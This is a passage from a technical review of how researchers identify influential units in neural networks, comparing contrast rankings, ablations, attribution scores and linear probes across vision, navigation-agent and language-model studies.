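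Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks develop these channels if they can do without them. They trained ten copies of a larger network, ResNet-50, for 90 epochs (passes through the training photographs). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, and in the early and middle layers it fell quickly over the next few.

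Ranadive and colleagues set channels to zero at different points in training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the early and middle layers, removing the selective channels did more damage near the start of training than later, although this was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. Removing random channels still did more damage at every stage. In the last group of layers, removing the selective channels did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

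Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training also left the network permanently worse, unless the researchers later removed the penalty. A penalty that began after the first epoch had little effect. The selective channels in those layers of a trained network may therefore be left over from an earlier stage of training when they were useful.

This matters for Liu and Borisyuk's agents because their landmark scores also changed a lot during training. Ablating units only in the finished agent would not show whether the same units had helped it learn the maze. The agents' recurrent layer comes just before the network splits into actor and critic, so it might behave more like the last layers of ResNet-50 than the early ones, but this is a guess because image classification and navigation are very different tasks.

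### Units for finding a target in a room

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) ablated units in agents that move through simulated rooms. One agent had to find a named object, such as a bowl. Its network had a 512-unit recurrent layer of the same type that Liu and Borisyuk used.

The researchers made the agent follow routes that a person had recorded, including deliberate collisions and repeat visits, and saved the activations. They then trained a predictor made of decision trees to tell from all 512 activations whether the target was visible. Finally, they used SHAP to rank units by how much each contributed to the predictor's output, rather than by subtracting activity with the target out of view from activity with it in view. SHAP adds the units to the predictor in different orders and averages how much the prediction changes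 when a given unit is added.

This ranking can differ a lot from a ranking by contrast. If two units carry the same signal, both have a large contrast, but the predictor may rely mainly on one. A unit with no contrast can rank highly if it makes another unit's activity more useful to the predictor.

To measure the damage, Dwivedi and colleagues set the chosen units to their averages and recorded the success rate and the path efficiency. The standard efficiency score, SPL, gives each successful episode more credit the closer the agent's path is to the shortest one:

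$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k\,\frac{\ell_k}{\max(p_k,\ell_k)}$$

Here $S_k$ is 1 if the agent succeeded in episode $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\ell_k$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p_k$ is the length of the path the agent took. The intact agent found the object in 45.8% of episodes and had an SPL of 0.23.

Removing the 10 units most useful for predicting target visibility reduced SPL (success weighted by path length) far more than removing 50 random units. The success rate began to fall only when more target units were removed. With a few units gone, the agent seemed to have trouble recognising the target and wandered for longer, but it often still reached it. Measuring only the success rate would therefore have understated the effect of removing the first 10.

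Random units were the weaker of the two controls, because Dwivedi and colleagues did not match them for activity. For the other control, they removed the units that best predicted whether the space ahead was clear, chosen with the same kind of predictor. This reduced SPL less than removing target units did and raised the success rate, perhaps because the agent explored more. The comparison makes it less likely that removing any set of predictive units would have caused the same damage.

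Their second task shows how easily units can be labeled with the wrong signal. The agent had to reach a given point and always received the point's distance and direction as input. Removing 50 random units made almost no difference, but removing the 50 units that best predicted the distance from the starting point reduced success almost to zero. The agent therefore seemed to need to know how far it had come.

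But six of those 50 units were also among the 50 best predictors of distance to the target, and removing only those six caused a drastic drop. The highest-ranked units for distance from the start were nearly constant during an episode, so replacing them with an average could hardly have changed anything. Researchers who ablate landmark units should also check which other signals those units carry.

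### Location tuning and influence on stopping

Hawes and Nolan compared several ways of choosing units from the 512 in the same agent's recurrent layer. One ranked units by the correlation between each unit's activity and the agent's location on the track. Another ranked them by their loading on a leading pattern of activity, which is how much each unit contributes to that pattern.

A third ranking ordered units by their directly measured effect on behaviour. The researchers fed the network a fixed series of inputs at constant speed and found where the agent was most likely to stop. They then repeated the run, blocking one unit's signal to the rest of the recurrent layer but leaving its connection to the output layers intact. The unit's displacement score was how far the most likely stopping place moved. Because the inputs were fixed, random variation in speed and the agent's own choices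 could not affect the score.

They found that neither location tuning nor loading identified the influential units. In one test, they took the 16 units whose activity was most closely correlated with location and zeroed either the eight with higher displacement scores or the eight with lower scores. In another, they took the ten units with the highest loadings on the second pattern and split them into two groups of five in the same way. Ablating units with similar activity or similar loadings could have markedly different effects on behaviour. The gradient term predicts this, since two units can have the same activity but very different outgoing connections.

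The researchers chose these units for their effect on the stopping place, so the size of their advantage over random units is not very informative. The split within the 16 location-tuned units is a fairer test because it compares units that would have ranked about equally in a recording. Even so, the researchers chose each half using the kind of effect they went on to measure. None of their rankings used the contrast between trials with and without the reward-zone signal, so the result is only indirect evidence about landmark-sensitive units.

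Testing the agent on both cued and uncued trials after an ablation helps to show what was damaged. On cued trials, a signal marks the reward zone, and on uncued trials the agent has to remember where the zone is. An ablation that harms performance only on uncued trials has probably damaged the agent's sense of position, while one that harms performance on both may have damaged its ability to stop. For example, when Hawes and Nolan rebuilt the recurrent weights from 128 components and halved the agent's speed, the agent no longer got rewards on uncued trials but still did well on cued ones.

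Cued trials are not a perfect control, however. The signal worked only when the network's activity represented a place near the reward zone, so damage to the position estimate can also impair performance on cued trials. A drop on both kinds of trial therefore does not rule out a specific effect on position.

### Restoring the units that respond to noise

The closest test of ranking units by contrast comes from radar images. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied SARMAE, a network that reconstructs hidden parts of a radar image from the visible parts. They generated artificial scenes and added speckle, a grainy noise found in radar images, to create pairs of inputs that differed only in the noise.

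Instead of removing units, they restored them. While the network processed a noisy image, they replaced chosen activations with those from the clean version and measured how much of the lost quality came back. If $r^C$, $r^S$ and $r^G$ are the correlations between the reconstruction and the true scene for the clean, noisy and restored runs, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } (r^G-r^S)}{\text{average of } (r^C-r^S)}$$

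They identified 36 units that responded more strongly to speckle than to the most similar other stimulus, even with parts of the image hidden. Restoring all 36 made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5% (95% confidence interval −4.9% to −0.1%).

Contrasts can still be useful. Singh and Krishna also ranked the units in one early layer by the average size of the difference between their clean and noisy activations, which is the paired score $M_i$. For a third ranking, called attribution, they multiplied each difference by the gradient of the reconstruction score, as in the formula for $\Delta y$. They chose the units on one set of scenes and tested them on another.

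| How the 64 units were chosen | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Difference times gradient | 44.7% |
| Size of the difference | 29.1% |
| At random (three sets) | 0.2% to 5.1% |

The contrast alone did far better than chance, and adding the gradient improved recovery by about half. The 36 speckle-selective units were chosen by a different test, which required them to prefer speckle to similar patterns. They were also fewer and scattered over 12 layers. But their number and layers do not explain their failure. In a follow-up with equal numbers of units in the deeper layers, those chosen by attribution recovered 18.8% and those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1%.

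The advantage of ranking units by contrast did not carry over reliably to a second network, trained on ordinary photographs. Under two ways of scaling the input, units ranked by contrast recovered −1.1% and 4.4%, while units ranked by attribution recovered 18.0% and 12.1%. Random sets recovered less than 1%.

A landmark can also be more useful to a network than speckle is. A maze agent can use the pink wall to choose a route, but a network that reconstructs a scene has to filter out the noise, so units that signal only noise are of little use to it. The failure of the speckle-selective units is therefore a reason for caution in labelling units by their selectivity, but it is weak evidence that units selective for a useful landmark would fail in the same way.

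Singh and Krishna also tested whether the 64 attribution-ranked units had their effect by changing the 36 speckle-selective units later in the network. They restored the 64 while holding the 36 at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained.

The same 64 units could look helpful or harmful depending on what replaced their noisy activations. Clean activations from the correct scene recovered 44.4%, but clean activations from another scene of the same type gave −20.2%, although the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size at every image position. Using the units' average clean values was also harmful, at −34.4%.

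The units that best repaired the damage from speckle carried information about the scene even in clean images. Setting them to their averages on clean images lowered the correlation between the reconstruction and the scene by 0.042. Doing the same to any of six control sets, matched for layer and approximately for the size of the change, lowered it by at most 0.002.

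## The same contrast in language models

Language models provide the broadest test of whether ranking units by contrast finds the units a network uses. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Researchers again contrast two sets of inputs and ablate the top-ranked units, but they have done this on dozens of models, whereas most ablation studies in vision and navigation used one or two networks.

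The main difference from the maze experiment is that researchers cannot remove a false belief from a story and leave the rest unchanged, as they can with the cheese in an image of a maze. They have to compare false-belief stories with a substitute, such as stories about an out-of-date photograph, so the contrast includes every other difference between the two kinds of story. The contrast also misses units the model uses equally for both sets of inputs. For example, comparing easy and hard sums will not reveal units that the model uses equally for both, even if it cannot add without them.

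### Sentences against strings of non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, taken from brain imaging research. Models split non-words into many pieces, so the researchers cut the inputs to at most 12 tokens to keep both sets similar in length.

All the models were transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each read a shared list of numbers and add their results to those numbers. AlKhamissi and colleagues counted each number in the list after each block as a unit, so a model with 32 blocks and a list of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. They recorded the units at the last token, ranked them by the $t$-statistic for the difference in activation size, and set the top 1% to zero.

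Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and ablating random units did not change this. Ablating the language units made it mostly repeat the word "fool". Across ten models, ablating language units that made up only 0.125% of all units lowered the average score on BLiMP, a grammar test, from 82.7% to 71.7%. Ablating random sets of the same size left it at 82.5%.

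The ablation results are strong evidence that the models use the selected units, but they do not show that the units are specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that the ablated models could not make sense of their input, so they would fail any task given in words. People with damage to the brain's language areas, by contrast, often keep their ability to reason and do arithmetic. The recordings are better evidence of specificity, because on new stimuli the units responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled nonsense. They also responded more to English than to equations or computer code.

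### Hard sums and false beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two contrasts for more specific abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, they compared 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 sums using numbers up to 20. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text. They tested the reasoning units on MATH, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, and the theory of mind units on ToMi, a set of questions about where characters think an object is.

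This table averages the published scores for individual models. Each row covers ten models, but most of those in the first row are different from those in the other two rows.

| Contrast | Test | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and non-words | BLiMP | 82.7% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| Hard and easy sums | MATH | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| False beliefs and false photographs | ToMi | 64.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% |

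Chance accuracy is 50% on BLiMP and ToMi and 25% on MATH. Selecting units by contrast clearly beats selecting them at random for language, barely beats it for reasoning, and does not beat it for theory of mind.

In Phi-3.5, one of the ten models, ablating the theory-of-mind units cut accuracy on false-belief questions from 50.7% to 17.8%, far below chance, but raised accuracy on true-belief questions from 86.4% to 98.5%. The ablated model apparently almost always chose the object's real location, whatever the character believed. Ablating random units had nearly the same effect (17.8% and 96.9%). Without the random control and the true-belief questions, the drop in false-belief accuracy would have looked like the loss of a specific ability.

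In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated both contrasts on 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also take images. The models had 3 to 90 billion weights. The researchers set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing the bottom 1% and 15 random samples of 1% each.

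Ablating the top units did not do significantly more damage than ablating the controls on any of the six tests, three of theory of mind and three of mathematical or visual reasoning. On MATH, ablating the bottom units did significantly more damage than ablating either the top or the random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the units chosen with sums did more damage than ablating those chosen with false-belief stories.

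These results are good evidence against using either contrast to find the units for a specific ability. The result for the bottom units is harder to interpret because the paper describes them in two ways. The main text says they have the lowest activation during the task, while the appendix says the lowest $t$-values. A $t$-value can be negative, so the lowest values belong to units that respond more strongly to easy sums than to hard ones. These units have a large contrast in the opposite direction, so there is no reason to expect them to be irrelevant to mathematics. If the appendix is right, Jamaa and colleagues compared two groups of sensitive units.

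Their small number of stimuli may also be partly responsible. With ten stories per condition, a unit with a d' of 1 typically has a $t$ of about $1 \times \sqrt{10/2} \approx 2.2$. If no unit distinguished the two kinds of story, the top 1% of units would still have a $t$ above about 2.55 by chance. Many units that respond to false beliefs could therefore miss the cutoff while insensitive ones pass it. With 100 stories per condition, the same unit would typically have a $t$ of about 7.

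There were 100 sums of each kind, so a shortage of stimuli cannot explain the poor results with sums. But the contrast between the two kinds is narrow, because both involve only addition and subtraction and differ mainly in the size of the numbers. The MATH benchmark also covers geometry, algebra and probability. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the stimuli.

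### Grammar errors and larger sets of stories

Localizers did better in the study of grammar by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who chose units by how differently they responded to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each grammatical phenomenon, the researchers selected units using half of the sentence pairs, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, across seven models and 67 phenomena.

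| Share of units ablated | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Removing the selected units did 5.5 times as much damage as removing random ones when the set was 0.5% of all units, but only 1.2 times as much when it was 5%. Removing 5% of the units harms a model so much that the choice of units hardly matters. A study that used only large sets could therefore miss a real difference.

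The averages also hide large differences between models. At 1%, ablating the selected units lowered Gemma's accuracy by 20.91 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.76. Ablation did not reduce accuracy more for the phenomena whose selected units were most consistent across the two halves of the data. A unit can respond reliably to a grammatical error without having much effect on the model's judgement of the sentence.

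In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of theory-of-mind stories by having GPT-5 write 100 new stimuli for each condition, 1,400 in total, based on ones used in brain imaging. In one of the four sets, the two conditions are closely matched because they share the same story and differ only in the question. For example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro and Ben rejects it. One version asks what Ben believes about Nora's offer, and the other asks how much money he now has.

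They also chose clearer control units. Instead of taking the lowest $t$-values, they took the same number of units with $t$-values closest to zero.

Across 20 language models, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tests by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical model (95% credible interval 0.14 to 0.35). Ablating the control units, which had almost no contrast, did about three quarters as much damage, a difference of only 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11). If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for this kind of statistical model, 0.06 is about 1.3 percentage points for a language model that scores 70%.

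This advantage came mainly from two sets of stories, one about false beliefs and one about bargaining games. Ablating units chosen with stories about irony and deceit did no more damage than ablating their controls, which Tsvilodub and colleagues find puzzling. In the models they tested further, ablating the units from the two successful sets also impaired entity tracking, the ability to keep track of objects as a text describes changes to them. The units may therefore help a model follow any story in which things move or change, whether or not it involves beliefs.

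### How zeroing a unit can damage any ability

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations in language models are seldom zero, so zero ablation often sets a unit to an unusual value. A drop in performance may therefore come from that value instead of the loss of the unit's signal.

The problem is most serious for outliers, which are units with far larger activations than the rest. Many transformers divide the running list by its typical size before a block uses it:

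$$\hat h_j = \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}}$$

Here $h_j$ is one of the $d$ numbers in the list. Suppose the list has 4,096 numbers, of which 4,095 have a size of 1 and one is always 200, so the divisor is about 3.3. Setting the outlier to zero lowers the divisor to about 1, and the next block receives the remaining numbers at about 3.3 times their usual size. The model might then fail at grammar, sums and stories, even though the outlier carried no information about any of them.

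Outliers can be in any of the groups that these studies compare. An outlier whose activity doesn't depend on the stimuli has a $t$-value near zero and could be among the control units of Tsvilodub and colleagues. One whose activity varies slightly but reliably with the stimuli could be in the top 1%. If a model has ten outliers, a random 1% of its units has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a random 5% has about a 40% chance. This might partly explain why random ablation did so much damage at 5% in the grammar study, though removing five times as many ordinary units would also do more damage.

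AlKhamissi and colleagues found that ablating a random 0.5% of units in Gemma-2B left the BLiMP score almost unchanged at 80.9%, but ablating a random 1% lowered it to 72.2%. No other model lost nearly as much from random ablation. The score is an average over three random draws, so a single draw that included an important unit or an outlier could explain the drop.

The control that Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran with relabelled sentences cannot rule out outliers that also have a real contrast. They also repeated the ablation with averages instead of zeros. Ablating the selected units this way reduced performance by 7.88 points, compared with 5.82 for random units, so the gap shrank from 5.9 points with zeros to 2.1 with averages.

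Mean ablation was a weak check here. In five of the seven models, it did almost the same damage as zeroing the units, because the average activations were very close to zero. The paper also leaves unclear whether each unit received its own average or all units shared one. If they shared one, an outlier would still have lost nearly all its activation.

### Using activations from an alternative question

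In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) mainly ablated units by resampling, which avoids this problem. Every item in their 46 tasks has an alternative version with a different correct answer, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15, and they took the replacement activations from that version. An outlier activation that is near 200 in both versions stays near 200, so later blocks don't receive a very unusual input.

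They also chose the units differently, using the attribution score that did better than contrast alone in Singh and Krishna's study of radar images. Here the score used the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer. They then ablated the top 0.1% of units for one task and tested the model on each of the other 45 tasks.

The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Across six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and 2.5% on tasks of a different kind.

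| Source of the ablated units | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is better evidence of specific abilities than a comparison with random units, because one procedure selected the same number of units for each task. Testing on other tasks also reduces circularity. The attribution score estimates the effect of the same replacement that the researchers later make, so a drop on the task used to select the units would be less surprising.

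After AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the units found by the earlier language localizer, models could hardly produce a sentence. After Han and colleagues ablated theirs, models made grammatical errors but could still mostly reason. The stimuli may be one reason for this difference. Almost any unit that responds to meaningful text can distinguish a sentence from a string of non-words, whereas "the key is" and "the keys are" differ only in number.

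Resampling probably does not explain the success, though, because Han and colleagues got similar results when they ablated the units with zeros or averages. Two other changes could matter more. One is the gradient, and the other is where the units are in the network. If $h_0$ is the running list at the start and $u_k$ is what block $k$ adds, then after block $\ell$ the list is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} u_k$$

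The localizer studies set entries of $h_\ell$ to zero, which deletes everything the earlier blocks had added to those entries. Han and colleagues ablated units inside the blocks, so zeroing one removed only its contribution to a single $u_k$. This disturbs the network much less and leaves any outliers in the running list mostly intact.

### More than one set of units for the same ability

Different ways of ranking units can select different sets that cause similar damage when ablated, so the top-ranked units may not be the only ones that support an ability. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared their usual selection with a stricter one, in which a unit had to distinguish every kind of theory-of-mind story in a set from every kind of control story. The two selections shared 50% of their units for false-belief stories and 66% for stories about irony and deceit. Ablating either selection had about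 the same effect. Losing the shared units may cause most of the damage, or different units may be able to perform the same function. Ablating the shared and unshared units separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

Hanna and colleagues found stronger evidence that the units for an ability are not unique. They looked for circuits, small sets of components and connections that still perform a task when the researcher replaces the activity of everything else. An ablation shows at most that a model needs certain units, but a circuit must also be sufficient for the task.

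Researchers found circuits in five models for five tasks that depend on the form of language and five that depend on reasoning, facts or social understanding. The circuits for different language-form tasks shared few connections, but they performed the other language-form tasks better than the remaining five tasks. Circuits with mostly different connections can therefore support similar abilities. Han and colleagues' sets of top units also overlapped only modestly. Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of their top units on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds.

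This makes the importance of a single unit hard to measure. None of these ablations measured it directly, because they removed many units at once, and with redundancy, the effect of removing a group may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each unit alone. Tsvilodub and colleagues accept that their ablations are coarse and recommend activation patching for claims about single units.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

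Model size probably does not explain why localizers worked in some studies and not in others. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible difference in the effect of ablation between small, medium and large models, and Jamaa and colleagues studied a similar range of model sizes.

The number of units explains the grammar results better than the theory-of-mind results. The advantage of the grammar units almost disappeared when the set was large. But when AlKhamissi and colleagues increased their theory-of-mind ablation from 1% to 2% of units, the average ToMi score was 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random units, so a larger set helped only slightly. They did not try a smaller set.

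Too few stories probably contributed to the poor theory-of-mind results, since Tsvilodub and colleagues found a small advantage with 100 stories per condition. But they also changed the content of the stories, the control units and the tests. Repeating their selection with only ten stories per condition would show how much the number of stories matters.

How researchers score answers could also affect the results, and none of these studies isolated its effect. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, while Jamaa and colleagues made the model generate the letter of its chosen answer. A damaged model might still give the right answer the highest probability but fail to produce a letter, which would count as a loss of mathematical ability or theory of mind.

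The missing gradient is the most plausible explanation for the weak results with sums and false beliefs. Singh and Krishna tested this directly in image networks, but Han and colleagues did not report how well ranking by contrast alone would have done on their 46 tasks. Ranking the same units with and without the gradient, using the same pairs of questions and replacement activations, would separate the gradient's effect from the other differences between these studies.

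## Probes that read the landmark from many units together

Ranking units by contrast evaluates each unit separately, but the next layer of the network receives input from many units at once. A probe also combines units, so it can find landmark information that no single unit shows clearly.

### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the results:

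$$s = \sum_i w_i a_i + b$$

If $s$ is above zero, the probe predicts that the landmark is present. Logistic regression, a common training method, converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. It adjusts the probe's weights $w_i$ and offset $b$, but not the network's own weights, to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

The probe's accuracy on its training data is weak evidence that the units carry information about the landmark. Suppose a researcher averages the activity of 64 units over each of 100 episodes, the number Liu and Borisyuk recorded at each checkpoint, and labels the episodes at random. A linear probe has 65 adjustable numbers, enough to separate the two groups perfectly for more than 99% of such labellings. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on new episodes, just as a ranking of units has to be tested.

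A probe can still pass this test by memorising. If the agent visits certain squares mostly when the wall is absent, the probe could learn to recognise those squares. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, check for this with selectivity, a measure Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. In a maze, every square would get an arbitrary label instead.

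### The difference vector as a probe

The difference vector is a linear probe that needs no training beyond computing two averages. The researcher uses each unit's contrast as its weight and sets the threshold midway between the average scores with and without the landmark.

How well this works depends on how the units vary. Let $c$ be the difference vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which holds each unit's variance and how much each pair of units varies together, averaged over the two conditions. A probe with weights $w$ then has

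$$d'(w) = \frac{w^\top c}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

and the weights that make this as large as possible are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}c$. If all units have the same variance and vary independently, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only rescales $c$, so the difference vector is the best linear probe.

Unequal variances alone can make the difference vector differ from the best probe. Suppose units A and B from the earlier table vary independently, with contrasts of 0.2 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 0.2 and 4. The difference vector gives B five times the weight of A, while the best probe gives A 80 times the weight of B. Reading both units with the difference vector gives a d' of 0.26, much worse than the 1.0 from reading A alone. The best probe reaches 1.03.

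The difference vector can still work better than a probe that uses the covariance matrix when there are few recordings. The covariance matrix of 64 units has 2,080 separate entries, and 100 episodes are too few to estimate them well.

### A useful unit with no contrast

Variation that several units share causes a more serious mismatch. Let $L$ be 1 when the landmark is present and 0 when it is absent, and let two units have the activations

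$$a_1 = L + z + e_1, \qquad a_2 = z + e_2$$

Here $z$ is variation that both units share, which might be the agent's distance from the nearest wall. It has a variance of 4, while the private parts, $e_1$ and $e_2$, each have a variance of 0.01.

The difference vector is $(1, 0)$, so unit 2 looks irrelevant. But the best weights are

$$\Sigma^{-1}c = \begin{pmatrix} 4.01 & 4 \\ 4 & 4.01 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 50 \\ -50 \end{pmatrix}$$

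Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels $z$ and leaves the landmark signal and a little private variation. The accuracies in this table hold for normal distributions and a landmark present half the time.

| What the probe reads | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 alone, as the difference vector does | 0.5 | 60% |
| Unit 2 alone | 0 | 50% |
| Both, with weights of about 50 and −50 | 7.1 | 99.98% |

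Ranking units by contrast would put unit 2 last, although the probe is nearly useless without it. The network may also depend on unit 2. If a later unit calculates $a_1 - a_2$, replacing unit 2 with its average leaves $z$ uncancelled and lowers the later unit's d' from 7.1 to 0.5. Resampling unit 2 from a matched pair would miss this effect, because its activation is nearly the same with and without the landmark. The replacement that best isolates a unit's response to the landmark therefore misses a unit that helps by cancelling something else.

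### Large weights on uninformative units

The same example shows that a large probe weight is not evidence that a unit responds to the landmark. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave this warning to researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings. They imagine a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut, and who could remove the wrong tissue and leave behind the tissue that should come out.

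In one example, the average of channel 1 differs by 3 between two conditions, while the average of channel 2 is the same in both. Because the two channels vary together, the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. Nonzero weights on both channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal.

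Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert the weights into something easier to interpret. For a probe with a single score, the converted weights are

$$p \propto \Sigma_x w$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix over all the recordings. This amounts to finding how strongly each unit varies with the probe's score. In the two-unit example, it turns $(50, -50)$ back into a multiple of $(1, 0)$, which is the contrast.

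As Haufe and colleagues note, replacing the probe's score with the real label gives each unit's covariance with the label, and for ordinary least-squares probes this exactly equals the covariance with the score. When the landmark is either present or absent, the covariance with the label is proportional to the difference between the unit's mean activity with and without the landmark. Someone who only wants to know which units respond to the landmark can therefore skip the probe and calculate that difference. The probe's weights show how to combine the units to detect the landmark. They match the difference in means only if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is unlikely in a layer whose units all process the same inputs.

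### Ranking units with a probe

Researchers have nevertheless used probes to rank units. Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings on M-BERT, a multilingual language model, using 768 units at a time. For the first, they trained a linear probe and ranked units by the size of their weights. For the second, they added units one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations. For the third, "Probeless", they ranked units by how much each unit's average activation differed between values of the feature. For a feature with two values, this is the absolute contrast.

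A common way to evaluate a ranking of units is to train a probe on the top ones and measure its accuracy, but this mixes up the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. In some of the 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical feature (such as number or tense) tested, the probe based on normal distributions did better with randomly chosen units, or even with the ranking reversed, than the linear probe did with its own top units. Part of that probe's accuracy came from memorising, since it had lower selectivity than the linear probe once the set of units was large enough.

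Probes did not do especially well with the units that Probeless ranked highest. But Antverg and Belinkov also modified the top units of each ranking and measured the effect on the model's predictions. By this test, the model used Probeless's top units more than those of either probe-based ranking. Probeless was also the most consistent across languages. For grammatical number in Spanish and French, 70 of its top 100 units were the same, compared with 13 expected by chance.

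This is encouraging for ranking units by contrast, and the two-unit example suggests a reason. A probe gives weight to units that help it cancel unwanted variation, whether or not the network cancels that variation the same way. But a fair comparison of rankings needs an intervention that does not depend on the contrast. For example, shifting every unit by its own contrast would hardly change unit 2, so the test would favour a ranking that leaves it out.

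Another approach is to limit how many units the probe can read, so that training also selects the units. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used such sparse probes to search language models for units that track particular features. Restricting the probe makes its result easier to check by hand, but if it could read only one of the two units above, training would select unit 1 and the probe would barely detect the landmark.

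### What an untrained network already contains

Probes need the same untrained baseline as contrasts, because random weights usually preserve much of the input's information in the activations. In the pink-wall maze, 24 of the agent's 36 inputs are colour codes, so a probe could detect a pink wall in view from the raw input. A probe that succeeds on the recurrent layer therefore shows little more unless the wall has gone out of view. Even then, an untrained recurrent layer may retain some information about recent inputs.

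*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) showed how much spatial information networks can contain without learning to navigate. The "cell types" are brain cells in rats and other animals that neuroscientists have named after their activity. Place cells are active when the animal is in one part of an enclosure, border cells when it is near an edge, and head-direction cells when it faces a particular way.

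The researchers built a virtual laboratory and took 24 views at each of 289 positions, giving 6,936 images. They ran the images through three object-recognition networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), none of them trained to navigate. Linear probes trained on 30% of the positions could estimate the viewer's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall at the remaining positions. Their errors were much smaller than those from guessing at random or always guessing the centre of the room. Probes on networks with random weights also did much better than guessing, although the untrained VGG-16 did less well than the trained one.

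Many units also met neuroscientists' criteria for place, border or head-direction cells, and most met more than one. For example, a unit counted as border-like if it scored above 0.5 on an index comparing its activity near a wall with its activity in the centre. Untrained networks also contained units that met these criteria.

Luo and colleagues then removed the units that best fitted a definition and retrained the probes on the rest. The errors hardly changed, even with a large share of the units removed, and removing random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest probe weights increased the errors more, but the probes could still decode location from the remaining units. Some of those large weights may belong to units that cancel unwanted variation, as in Haufe and colleagues' examples.

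Reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* for the journal *eLife* accepted that the untrained networks are a useful baseline but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. One reviewer suspected that this room's distinctive walls made location easy to read, and noted that animals' spatial cells keep working in the dark. Another asked why the analysis left out grid cells, which are active at regularly spaced locations. The most critical reviewer argued that many of the network's "border cells" responded to a wall only from a certain angle, unlike many border cells in the brain, and that few units were active in one place regardless of heading. To claim that the brain's cells are nothing special, the researchers would have to show that those cells are no better than the baseline.

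In a provisional reply, the authors said they had meant to offer a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. They said researchers should rule out this hypothesis before attributing a special role to a cell type. They defended linear probes as standard practice and planned to blur the images to resemble rodent vision and to vary the room.

For someone studying a landmark, the authors are right about the baseline, but the reviewers are right about the exclusion test. Retraining a probe without certain units shows whether the remaining units contain the same information. It leaves the network itself intact, and these networks did not navigate. The most critical reviewer asked for the missing experiment, which would remove a network's spatially tuned units while it navigates.

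### Why a network may ignore decodable information

A probe can use any combination of units, including combinations that the network's weights don't pass on to the rest of the network. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) give a related warning about brain recordings, that a decoding model is not in general a model of how the brain processes information.

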